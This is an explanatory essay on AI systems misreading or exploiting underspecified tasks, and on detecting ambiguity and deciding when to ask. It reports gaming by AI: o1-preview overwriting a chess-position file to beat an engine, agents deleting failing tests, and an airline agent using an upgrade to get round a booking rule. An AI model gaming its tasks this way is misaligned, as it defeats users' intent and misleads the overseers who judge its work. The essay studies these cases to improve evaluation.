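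Users may not realise that they have left a convention unstated, because the term is unambiguous to anyone who works with the website. Feng and colleagues could easily have added the website's definitions to each prompt. This might have prevented many of the misreadings, though they do not report testing it.

Definitions would not have helped with Problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Aletheia solved this nontrivial problem as written, but outside experts then established that Erdős's own formulation was flawed and that he had intended a different problem. Feng and colleagues spent longer working out what each problem was supposed to mean, and whether someone had already solved it, than on any other step. The number of meaningfully correct answers kept falling as they did so.

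### Why correct answers can be mostly vacuous

A system can produce results like these without looking for easy readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it attempts 700 hard tasks and misreads 70 of them as easy ones. It solves 90% of the easy versions and 1% of the other 630 tasks. It then gives 63 correct answers to the wrong question (matching the total in the previous experiment by coincidence) and about 6 to the right one. Misreading only one task in ten means that about 91% of its correct answers are to the wrong question.

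The reason is selection. Misreading a task as an easy one greatly improves the chance of a correct answer, and anyone who keeps only the correct answers keeps most of these and almost none of the honest attempts at the hard version. In general, if a share q of tasks is misread as easy, the success rate on those is s, and the success rate on the rest is r, then

vacuous share of correct answers = qs ÷ [qs + (1 − q)r].

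The next table shows how the share changes with q and r when s stays at 90%. All the inputs are invented.

| Tasks misread as easy | Success rate on the rest | Vacuous share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 3% | 1% | 74% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 25% | 29% |

A success rate of 1% was realistic for open Erdős problems in early 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts, of which one to two percent succeeded. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 problems that were all open in August 2026, already lists 17 as solved. That count includes any solutions found without AI and covers a selected set of problems, so it is not a success rate for a particular system. Still, it suggests that the bottom row of the table, where vacuous answers no longer dominate, is becoming more realistic.

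The same effect can arise in ordinary work. Suppose a company gives an agent a long list of software bugs and counts the tickets it closes with all tests passing. If some tickets have a trivial reading, such as removing an error message instead of the fault that triggers it, those tickets will be over-represented among the closed ones, especially when the real faults are hard to fix.

### Where the wording goes wrong

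Turning an informal problem into Lean forces someone to fill in every gap, so mistakes made along the way show where the gaps are. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including Google DeepMind's version of Problem 728. Its maintainers have fixed 291 statements that failed to capture the intended problem. They sort such errors by where they enter:

- **Translation:** the informal problem is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it.
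- **Underspecified:** the informal problem is accurate but leaves out a detail, usually a convention its readers would know.
- **Source:** the informal problem itself is not what its author intended.

In the proof assistant Lean, the value of 1 / 2 × 2 depends on the type of number. For fractions, it is 1. For natural numbers, Lean rounds the division down, so 1 / 2 is 0 and the whole expression is 0. A mathematician would rarely think to specify the type, but Lean cannot evaluate the expression without it.

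Erdős Problem 978 omitted several conditions. It asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. For k = 3 that power is 1, so the values could not have any prime factors, which makes the question pointless. Attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new informal version, which requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divide every value of f. An expert reader might have assumed some of these conditions.

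Translation caused most of the 291 errors. Two of its subtypes, which the paper calls misrepresentation and semantic errors, together account for 83%. This need not conflict with the finding that Aletheia mostly went wrong over conventions, because the two projects counted different things. *Formal Conjectures* covers errors that people and AI tools made while writing Lean, whether or not the errors made a problem easier. Feng and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so they saw only misreadings that left a problem the system could solve.

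Review does not remove all such errors. *Formal Conjectures* audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 that did not match the informal problem. Seven differed slightly but were at least as difficult as the original, four could not be proved at all, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could let a system succeed on an easier problem. With the invented success rates above, however, even a 3% share of such statements would make about three quarters of the correct answers vacuous.

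The maintainers also treat an easy success as a sign that a statement may be faulty. They regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the whole collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and these runs mostly uncover faulty statements. Whenever an open problem is solved, a person checks that the statement is right.

### Misreading, convenience and exploitation

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task or score while defeating its purpose. The term describes an outcome that different processes can produce. In an honest misreading, the system misunderstands what the user meant and tries to do what it thinks the task requires. In a convenient reading, it chooses an interpretation because it makes the task easier, giving little weight to what the user wanted. In knowing exploitation, it recognises the intended reading and departs from it anyway.

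An agent asked to make a program's tests pass might delete a failing test because it believes the test is obsolete, because deletion is quicker than repair, or because it knows that nobody will check. The finished answer is often the same in all three cases, but these causes call for different remedies. A glossary may correct an honest misreading, but it will do little about a system that already knows what the user meant.

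The share of vacuous answers among the correct ones cannot show whether Aletheia misreads problems honestly or for convenience, since selection alone can make that share very high. The incorrect answers are more informative. A system that misreads honestly should sometimes misread tasks as harder than they are, and those attempts will usually fail. Finding many such cases among Aletheia's 137 flawed answers would suggest honest misreading, while convenience would be a more likely explanation if nearly all its misreadings made the problem easier.

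An experiment could test for convenience by asking an agent to "summarise the main report" in a folder that holds an annual report and an audit report. In one version the annual report has five pages and the audit report 300, and in the other the lengths are swapped. An agent with a settled idea of "main" will choose the same report both times, while one that chooses the shorter report each time is choosing whichever takes less work. Bertran and colleagues found something comparable in data analysis, where openly encouraging AI analysts to look for favourable results changed which methods they chose and, as a result, their conclusions.

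To show that a model knowingly exploited the wording of a task, researchers need evidence that it had the intended reading available. They can ask the model, in a separate session, what the person who wrote the task probably wanted. A correct reply shows that the model could have worked out the intention, but not that it did so during the task. The model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence if the model states the intended reading there and then sets it aside. Reasoning that omits the intended reading does not show that the model was unaware of it, because a model may leave out something that influenced its answer.

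In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against a powerful chess engine. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview overwrote the file that stored the position of the pieces, giving itself a winning game. In one run, it reasoned that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The task did not say which means were allowed, and the model identified the reading most people would assume before acting on a different one.

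Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, describes a less clear-cut case. In a simulated customer-service test, an airline's written policy barred changes to flights booked in basic economy, but it let those passengers change cabin and allowed flight changes in other cabins. When a customer asked to change a basic economy flight, the model found that it could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The model failed the test because the expected answer was a refusal.

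Whether this was specification gaming depends on why the airline had the rule, which the policy's text does not settle. If the airline wanted to charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays for the upgrade is doing what it wanted. But the two steps defeat the rule's purpose if the airline wanted basic-economy bookings to stay fixed. The model was also serving both the airline and the customer, and the airline might not have accepted the reading that helped the customer.

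### Whether to answer what was written

There is a good case for a system answering the question as written and leaving the question's author to fix the wording if the answer is disappointing. Anyone can check whether a proof matches a written statement, but a system that second-guesses the author may solve a problem nobody posed. A literal reading is also easier to predict, which matters to a user who has chosen the words carefully.

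Literal answers can even improve the questions. The fast proof of Problem 124 exposed the missing hypothesis. If Aristotle had silently restored it, the flaw in two of Erdős's papers might have gone unnoticed for longer. According to *Formal Conjectures*, errors found while writing and testing Lean statements regularly lead Bloom to clarify the wording on the website.

But the author cannot always fix the statement. Erdős died in 1996, and other people have had to reconstruct what many of the problems meant. Even an author who is available may not realise that anything needs fixing, particularly if the answer is a finished proof with no mention of how easy it was. Literal answers also create work for their readers. The 50 vacuous solutions from Aletheia may have been easy to produce, but a mathematician had to discover that each one missed the point.

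When a user wants only information, the system can usually address both the literal question and the one the user probably intended. Given the literal version of Problem 728, it could report that a = n solves it at once, add that this is probably not what Erdős wanted, and then work on a version with a and b capped at (1 − ε)n. Reporting the shortcut adds a few sentences, and developers can train models to do it.

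Agreeing on the wording in advance is better still when a lot depends on the result. *Formal Conjectures* cites a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. The collection already contained a formal statement of the conjecture when the counterexample was announced, so mathematicians could check it against wording that nobody had chosen to suit it.

When a task calls for an action, an AI system often can't follow both readings. The airline agent could not both refuse the change and make it. But before altering the booking, it could have told the airline that the policy permitted an upgrade followed by a change, and asked whether that was intended. A customer on the line would have had to wait longer, and an airline that was happy to sell upgrades would have gained nothing from the question.

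## Noticing that a choice is being made

An agent can ask about a hidden parameter, or report the value it used, only if it has noticed that there is a choice to make. Most requests contain several hidden parameters that make no difference, so raising every one would be tiresome. The choices worth finding are those where a different value would change the result in a way the user would care about.

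### Testing whether a choice matters

The agent tests a choice by varying the hidden parameter and checking whether the result changes. Suppose a user asks it to delete the large files in a folder, and any threshold from 5 to 45 MB seems plausible. The table shows which files the agent would delete from two folders.

| Threshold | Folder with files of 1, 2, 3, 50 and 60 MB | Folder with files of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 MB |
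|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| 15 MB | 50, 60 | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| 25 MB | 50, 60 | 30, 40, 50 |
| 35 MB | 50, 60 | 40, 50 |
| 45 MB | 50, 60 | 50 |

In the first folder, any threshold between 3 and 50 MB gives the same result, so the agent can go ahead without deciding exactly what "large" means. In the second, every threshold in the table gives a different result. The agent can find this out without trying every threshold, because the result changes only when the threshold passes the size of a file. The number of possible results is one more than the number of different file sizes within the plausible range, so the first folder has one possible result and the second has five.

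The answer depends on which thresholds count as plausible. A threshold of 1 GB might be sensible on an office drive, but it would delete nothing from either folder. An agent that considers 1 GB plausible should therefore treat the choice as important in the first folder too. The agent also has to judge whether the user would care about the difference. If the 30 MB file is a spare copy, deleting it may not matter.

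The same test works for other hidden parameters. An agent studying SPY could calculate the change in trading volume in both dollars and shares, and would find that one measure grew while the other declined. In Erdős Problem 728, adding a limit mattered because it ruled out the one-line solution, but choosing between the two proposed limits did not affect the final theorem. *LHAW* (2026) applies a similar idea to long agent tasks, sorting them by the end states that agents reach in repeated runs.

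Two readings can also give the same result now and different results later. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) gives the example "What is the tallest building in the world?" The answer may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the two readings would give different answers to a follow-up question about how tall the building is. A script with a 20 MB threshold that is harmless in the first folder today could delete the wrong files if the user saves it and runs it every month.

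The agent can only begin the test once it has identified a parameter to vary. Researchers have tried several ways of detecting that a request leaves something open.

### Listing the possible readings

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. It measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question received a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 50 and 55% on two sets of text questions.

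Nahum and colleagues instead have a model write out the readings. Given "When did the series *The Office* end?", the model might write one version about the American series and another about the British one. A second request groups versions that mean the same thing, and an optional third estimates how likely each reading is. The method then calculates the entropy of the readings, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

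H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of reading i. A single reading gives an entropy of 0, and two equally likely readings give 1. The probabilities matter for a question such as "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could concern Canadian or Australian money but probably concerns American. If the American reading has a probability of 95% and one other reading has 5%, the entropy is only about 0.29. An agent can also use such probabilities when it weighs the cost of asking against the cost of a wrong guess.

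Across three datasets, Nahum and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 63%, compared with 58% for asking the model directly and 61% for the best method that also generated answers to each version. On questions about databases, their method used about 200 tokens (word fragments) per question, while the two methods that generated answers used about 3,900 and 5,100.

Listing readings doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models. But the model may miss the reading the user had in mind or list readings that no user would intend. An AUROC of 63% is also far from reliable detection.

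### Comparing several answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. This requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For an agent, repeating every step is slow and expensive.

In the SPY studies, agents measured "volume" in either dollars or shares, and repeated runs would reveal this choice more reliably with some agents than with others. If each new run chose dollars or shares as often as the Claude agents did, five runs would include both measures about 91% of the time. At the Codex agents' rates, five runs would include both only about 13% of the time. Asking a Codex agent to list the possible meanings of "volume" might reveal the second one with much less computation than repeated runs.

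*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) tested this problem with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. A model could give different answers to a question with several acceptable ones, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", without any doubt about the question. When a detail was missing, models often settled on one reading and answered consistently, so they appeared more certain than when they got a clear question wrong.

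The researchers tested 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models, scoring how well each identified responses that should be rejected. A perfect method would score 1, and rejecting responses at random would score 0. The best score was 0.64 on clear questions with one answer and fell to 0.45 when the test also included ambiguous questions.

Chen and colleagues point out that a language model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and may remove the ambiguity in the process. To expose other readings, they instead made small mechanical changes to the question before each run, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or starting the question with "Hey so". This raised the average AUROC to between 61 and 64%, from at most 59% with the methods they compared it with. The improvement was uneven, and some results on text questions were still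 close to guessing.

A model's answers may disagree because it doesn't know the answer rather than because the question is ambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarifying the question greatly reduced disagreement caused by ambiguity but had little effect when the model lacked knowledge. An agent could therefore add "in dollars" or "in shares" to the question and check whether its answers to each version become consistent.

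### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, built one as follows:

1. They collected ambiguous and clear questions, with 400 of each for training.
2. They fed each question to a model and recorded the activations at one layer before the model began its answer.
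3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the question.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these averages whether the question was ambiguous, and tested it on 1,000 new questions of each kind.

The probes were right 91 to 97% of the time in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A few activations, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. Changing those activations could make a model decline or ask for clarification instead of answering directly, which suggests that the signal can influence what the model does.

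These accuracies are far higher than those of the other methods, but they don't necessarily show that the model recognises when a detail is missing. A probe can succeed by detecting superficial differences between two sets of questions. The ambiguous questions lacked details such as times and places, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether a question mentions a date.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how much such differences can matter. The study used five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 97 to 99%, but a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 87%.

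Wagner then used CREPE, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum. Some of them rest on a false assumption, as "Why is the Moon larger than the Earth?" would. The words alone gave 59% and the probes 69 to 73%, so the activations contained some information beyond the words, though much less than the first result suggested. On both datasets, a model's confidence in its answer was a poor indicator of whether a question should be answered as asked, with an AUROC of 54 to 67% on SelfAware and 50 to 58% on CREPE. It was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

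These figures are for questions with false assumptions, so they may not carry over exactly to questions with hidden parameters. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of a connection. It found that two small models had partly shared internal patterns for declining ambiguous questions and declining questions beyond their knowledge. Probes also need labelled examples and access to activations. Commercial providers could run probes themselves, but they rarely give customers access to activations.

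### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure which one to choose because several fit the description equally well, or because the user didn't mention a size. A single confidence score combines these doubts, although the agent needs to ask the user only about the size.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. Before each action, the agent rates its doubt from 0, when only one interpretation is correct, to 1, when critical details are missing. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state. The agent then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If its doubt is 0.5 or higher, it has to ask for clarification.

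Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of them. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls both when an agent misses an underspecified task and when it asks about a clear one. Separating the two doubts instead of reporting a single confidence score raised F1 by about 0.28 on each set of tasks, averaged over five models.

The results varied widely between models. For GPT-5.1, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.64 on household tasks but only from 0.13 to 0.15 on shopping tasks, where it still asked about just one in ten underspecified requests. The wording may explain part of this difference. Removing an object from a household task left an obviously incomplete instruction, such as "put something in container", but removing a colour from a shopping request left a product type and a price limit, which looks like an ordinary request.

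This method needs only a change to the prompt, but it relies on the model's judgement and uses up some of its attention. Across all the tasks and models, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. The drop was largest on harder tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of simulated websites fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev found that agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

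### How common underspecified questions are

Even an imperfect detector can give a rough idea of how often questions leave something out. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four popular tests of factual knowledge. The question in the title is underspecified because it leaves open which championship it concerns, what "richest" means and what point in time it refers to. The model labelled as underspecified 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several sources.

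The classifier was right on only 77% of 150 expert-checked questions. If it wrongly flags one in ten clear questions, more than half of the TriviaQA figure could be errors. The FRAMES figure is too high for such errors to explain, unless the classifier performs much worse on that dataset.

The researchers then had language models rewrite the underspecified questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 39% to 50%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's score rose by about 8 points, while Gemini's fell slightly. The rewriting models were given the expected answers, so they may have added clues as well as missing details. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the gains as an upper bound on what better wording can achieve.

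In these tests, a model usually can't ask for clarification. It gets the point if it guesses the expected reading, but not if it replies "Which championship?"

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models judge a question's ambiguity with how they answer it. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Ten models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, answered the questions and separately judged whether each was ambiguous. Each model did both tasks with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The table gives the results for six of the models.

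| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, without passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
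| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The first two columns show the judgements without passages. No model asked about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, although most identified well over half of them as ambiguous when told to judge.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but rarely reveal it. The second column weakens that conclusion, because several models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds, so it had little to reveal. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did distinguish them, by about 24 points, but still almost never asked for clarification.

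A low rate of questions also doesn't prove that the choices were unstated. The study counted any reply without a refusal or a question as a plain answer, even if it named the actress in each version of *Annie*. AmbigQA's annotators also listed every plausible answer they could find in Wikipedia, so some of the questions it labels ambiguous may have one reading that most people would accept.

Telling a model to point out false assumptions can make it object to sound questions too. When Wagner asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from CREPE, it challenged none of the false assumptions. With an added instruction to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, was an antibiotic. When Wagner used a probe to decide which questions should come with the instruction, the model objected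 to only 14% of the sound questions, but also challenged only 42% of the false assumptions.

### Why models answer anyway

Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models to hide their doubts because human raters reward answers that look helpful, but they do not test this. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions, which shows that training can change the habit but not where it came from.

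The format of the task also affects whether a model expresses doubt. In Su and Cardie's study, the prompt for judging questions offered "ambiguous" as one of two replies, while the other prompt asked for an answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models declined to answer true-or-false questions far more often when "Unknown" was an option. Without that option, they correctly answered most of the questions they had declined, so much of their apparent doubt came from the option itself.

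Allowing questions is not enough, though. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents damaged task descriptions and let them ask for what was missing. In one environment, 62 of GPT-5.6-Sol's runs succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one, and in 59 of those it asked no questions. These counts cover only failures, so they leave out any runs that succeeded because the agent asked a question.

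Models may also miss ambiguity because the context they are given looks sufficient. With Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80% without them. But passages do not always have this effect, since three of the ten models became better at spotting ambiguity, by 9 to 16 points. Passages may even help models target their requests for clarification. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and a slightly smaller share of the ambiguous ones. With passages, it asked for clarification on 0.5% of the clear questions and 2.4% of the ambiguous ones.

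Newer models may notice that something is missing without realising how much. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems in which they had to ask for the missing facts one at a time. In logic problems that lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. An agent with the same weakness might ask how big a "large" file is but not notice that the request leaves open whether to search the subfolders.

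## When to choose, when to say so and when to ask

When an agent finds an unstated parameter that matters, it can choose a value silently, choose one and tell the user, or ask. A question interrupts the user, a note takes time to read, and a wrong guess may spoil the work. The best option depends on how serious each of these drawbacks is in the given case.

### The cost of each option

Suppose the agent has a best guess at the missing value. The comparison uses six quantities, with all the costs in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time:

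- q is the chance that the guess is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong guess stands.
- c is the cost of a question, including any delay.
- d is the cost of reading a note that states the choice.
- r is the chance that the note leads the user to catch a wrong guess.
- R is the cost of repairing the work once the user has caught the error.

A silent choice costs nothing if the guess is right and L if it is wrong, so its expected cost is qL.

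With a stated choice, the user always spends d on reading the note. If the guess is wrong, the user either catches the error and pays R, or misses it and suffers L. The expected cost is

d + q(rR + (1 − r)L).

A question costs c whether or not the guess would have been right, provided that the user's answer settles the matter.

The table applies this to three tasks, with c = 1, d = 0.1 and r = 0.8 throughout. All the numbers are invented.

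| Task | q | L | R | Silent choice | Stated choice | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report how SPY's trading volume has changed | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | **0.82** | 1 |
| Delete the large files from a drive with no backup | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3.1 | **1** |
| Give a rough total of last month's expenses | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.05** | 0.13 | 1 |

In the first task, the agent guesses that "volume" means the number of shares. A user who wanted dollars could draw the wrong conclusion, but the calculation is easy to repeat. Stating the choice has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.82, slightly less than that of asking.

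The deleted files have the same chance of error and the same possible loss, but nobody can recover them, so R is as high as L. A note after the deletion wouldn't help, so the agent should ask first. The agent rounds the expenses to the nearest hundred without a note, because the user will probably be happy with that and even a short note would take more attention than it saves.

### How much doubt justifies a question

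Rearranging the formulas gives the level of doubt at which each option becomes worthwhile. Stating a choice is cheaper than making it silently when

d < qr(L − R).

Here qr is the chance that the guess is wrong and the user catches it, and L − R is the amount saved by catching it. Asking is better than a silent choice when c < qL, and better than a stated one when c − d < q(rR + (1 − r)L). With the other numbers unchanged, the best option depends on q as follows.

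| Task | Choose silently | State the choice | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | q below 1.3% | q from 1.3% to 37.5% | q above 37.5% |
| Deleting files | q below 10% | never | q above 10% |
| Rough total | q below 25% | q above 25% | never |

Asking about the rough total is never worthwhile, because the question burdens the user as much as the worst outcome would. For trading volume, a stated choice is best over a wide range, but this depends on the user reading the note. If the user is about to invest money based on the report and L rises to 100, the expected loss from a stated choice is 6.22, because the user still misses one error in five. Asking is then better whenever q is above about 4%, even though the calculation is as easy to repeat as before.

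Under the formula, a note about deleted files is a waste of time, but the user may still need to know which files are gone. An agent should report what it has deleted even when the report comes too late to change the outcome.

### Making a wrong guess cheaper

An agent can often change these expected losses before it chooses, most easily by looking for the answer. If checking the company's storage policy adds a loss of 0.1 and reduces the chance of a wrong threshold from 30% to 2%, then checking and silently deleting the files has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3, which is less than the loss from asking a question.

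The agent can also make the action reversible. Moving the large files to a holding folder instead of deleting them might reduce R from 10 to 0.5, which lowers the loss for a stated choice from 3.1 to 0.82. It then no longer needs to ask, as long as the user can wait a little for the disk space.

A third way is to guess on the safe side, choosing the value with the lowest expected loss even if it isn't the most probable one. The formula uses one value of L, but errors in different directions can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance that "large" means over 1 GB and a 30% chance that it means over 5 GB. If the agent deletes everything over 1 GB and the user meant 5 GB, the loss is 10, because files they wanted are gone. If it deletes only the files over 5 GB and the user meant 1 GB, the loss is 1, because they have to ask for the rest. The expected loss from a silent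 choice is therefore 3 for the 1 GB threshold and 0.7 for the 5 GB threshold. If the agent uses 5 GB and tells the user so, the expected loss falls to 0.52, with R at 0.5.

### Absent users and many small gaps

A question delays the work more when nobody is there to answer it. If the agent has to wait until morning, c might rise from 1 to 5, which is worse than the 3 for a silent deletion. The agent has better options than either. It can use the holding folder, or leave the deletion until the user returns and do other work in the meantime.

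Stating a choice is also less useful when the agent works overnight, because it may build many later steps on the guess. If this raises R from 0.5 to 6 in the trading-volume task, the loss from stating a choice is 2.14. The loss from asking before the user leaves is still 1, so an agent should look for important gaps when it starts a long job.

Suppose a task contains 20 gaps like the one in the rough total, each with a 5% chance of a wrong guess. The chance of at least one wrong guess is 64%, but the total expected loss from choosing silently is only 1. Asking about every gap would raise it to 20, and writing 20 separate notes would raise it to 2.6. A single short note covering all the gaps might add 0.3 for reading time. The total would then be 0.9 if the user still catches 80% of the errors, slightly better than silence, but 1.1 if the user skims the list and catches 40%.

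Grouping questions helps more with important gaps, because much of the burden of a question is the interruption. Suppose the interruption adds 0.7 units of burden and each answer adds 0.3. For three gaps like the one in trading volume, the total burden would be 2.46 if the AI stated its choices and 3 if it asked about each gap separately, but only 1.6 if it asked about all three in one message.

### When the estimates are wrong

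The comparison is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of q, and methods for estimating uncertainty are unreliable. For example, a Codex agent that almost always takes "volume" to mean shares would be unlikely to ask, and an investor who wanted dollars would get the wrong figure.

Underestimating q, the chance of choosing wrongly, is especially harmful when the action is irreversible. Suppose deleting the wrong files counts as a loss of 10 and asking a question counts as a loss of 1. An agent that sees a 5% chance of deleting the wrong files expects to lose 0.5 by not asking, so it goes ahead. If the real chance is 50%, the expected loss is 5, which is 4 more than the loss from asking. An agent that thinks the chance is 50% when it is 5% asks unnecessarily, but loses only 0.5 more than it would by going ahead. An agent that is unsure of its estimate should therefore lean towards asking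 before it does something it cannot undo.

The formula also assumes that the user knows the answer. If there is still a chance w that the value is wrong after the user replies, the expected loss from asking is c + wL. In the deletion task, if the user's reply is no more reliable than the agent's guess, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, compared with 3 for guessing. Someone who asks for "a reasonable sample size" because they know little about statistics is no more likely than the agent to choose a good one. Asking what the study is for might still help, since the user can answer that.

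Finally, options with the same average loss can have very different worst cases. A certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 both average 10, but a small company might survive only the first. The system's designers may want a fixed rule for such cases instead of leaving them to an agent's calculations.

### OpenAI's rules on assumptions and questions

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first version, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By October 2025 the heading also covered stating assumptions, and the text beneath it told models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user" (OpenAI, 2025). Models should first look for the missing information in the context, files or the web. They should then attempt the task and mention what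 information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with short exchanges, some of which mark a question as the wrong response:

- **Colleges in Rochester:** the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota is a violation.
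- **The roster of the Giants:** the model should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it remembers that the user supports one of them. Guessing without such context is a violation.
- **Translating Python into JavaScript:** a developer has asked for code and nothing else. The model should state its assumption about where the code will run in a comment inside the code, and should not ask.

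The JavaScript example is a case of the absent user, since the output may go to a program that could not answer a question. Rochester and the Giants seem to differ mainly in q, because one Rochester is a more likely guess than any one of the three teams. But the cost comparison gives less support for asking about the Giants. With q = 0.5, L = 1 and R = 0.5, the cost is 0.4 for naming the assumed team, 0.5 for guessing silently and 1 for asking. A user who gets the wrong roster can reply with the right team's name.

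OpenAI is more cautious about actions. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) had already warned about an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In the October version, when a user asks the model to clear old promotional emails from a mailbox, it offers to archive them instead of deleting them, and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving works like the holding folder, except that the model also waits for approval.

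For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope, which sets out what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants the model to book a business trip to London. The model lists its assumptions in one message, including non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether they are right. A single confirmation settles several gaps. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because people may get used to approving everything. In the formula, too many questions raise w, the chance that the value is still wrong after the user replies.

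Two of OpenAI's rules apply regardless of how the drawbacks of asking and not asking compare. One is that the model must stay within the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. A model with a $4,000 budget that finds a far better itinerary for $4,100 must ask, however confident it is that the user would agree.

The other concerns honesty. OpenAI says a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that knows SPY's volume fell in shares but rose in dollars could break this rule by reporting only that "volume fell", even if explaining the difference seemed not worth the user's time. The honesty rule also has more authority than the guidance on clarifying questions, because only an explicit instruction can override it. Context alone can override the guidance, as when a request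 for only code rules out a question.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It also argues that ambiguity causes bigger problems as models become more capable and act more independently.

### What the October 2026 version kept

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. The most important is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

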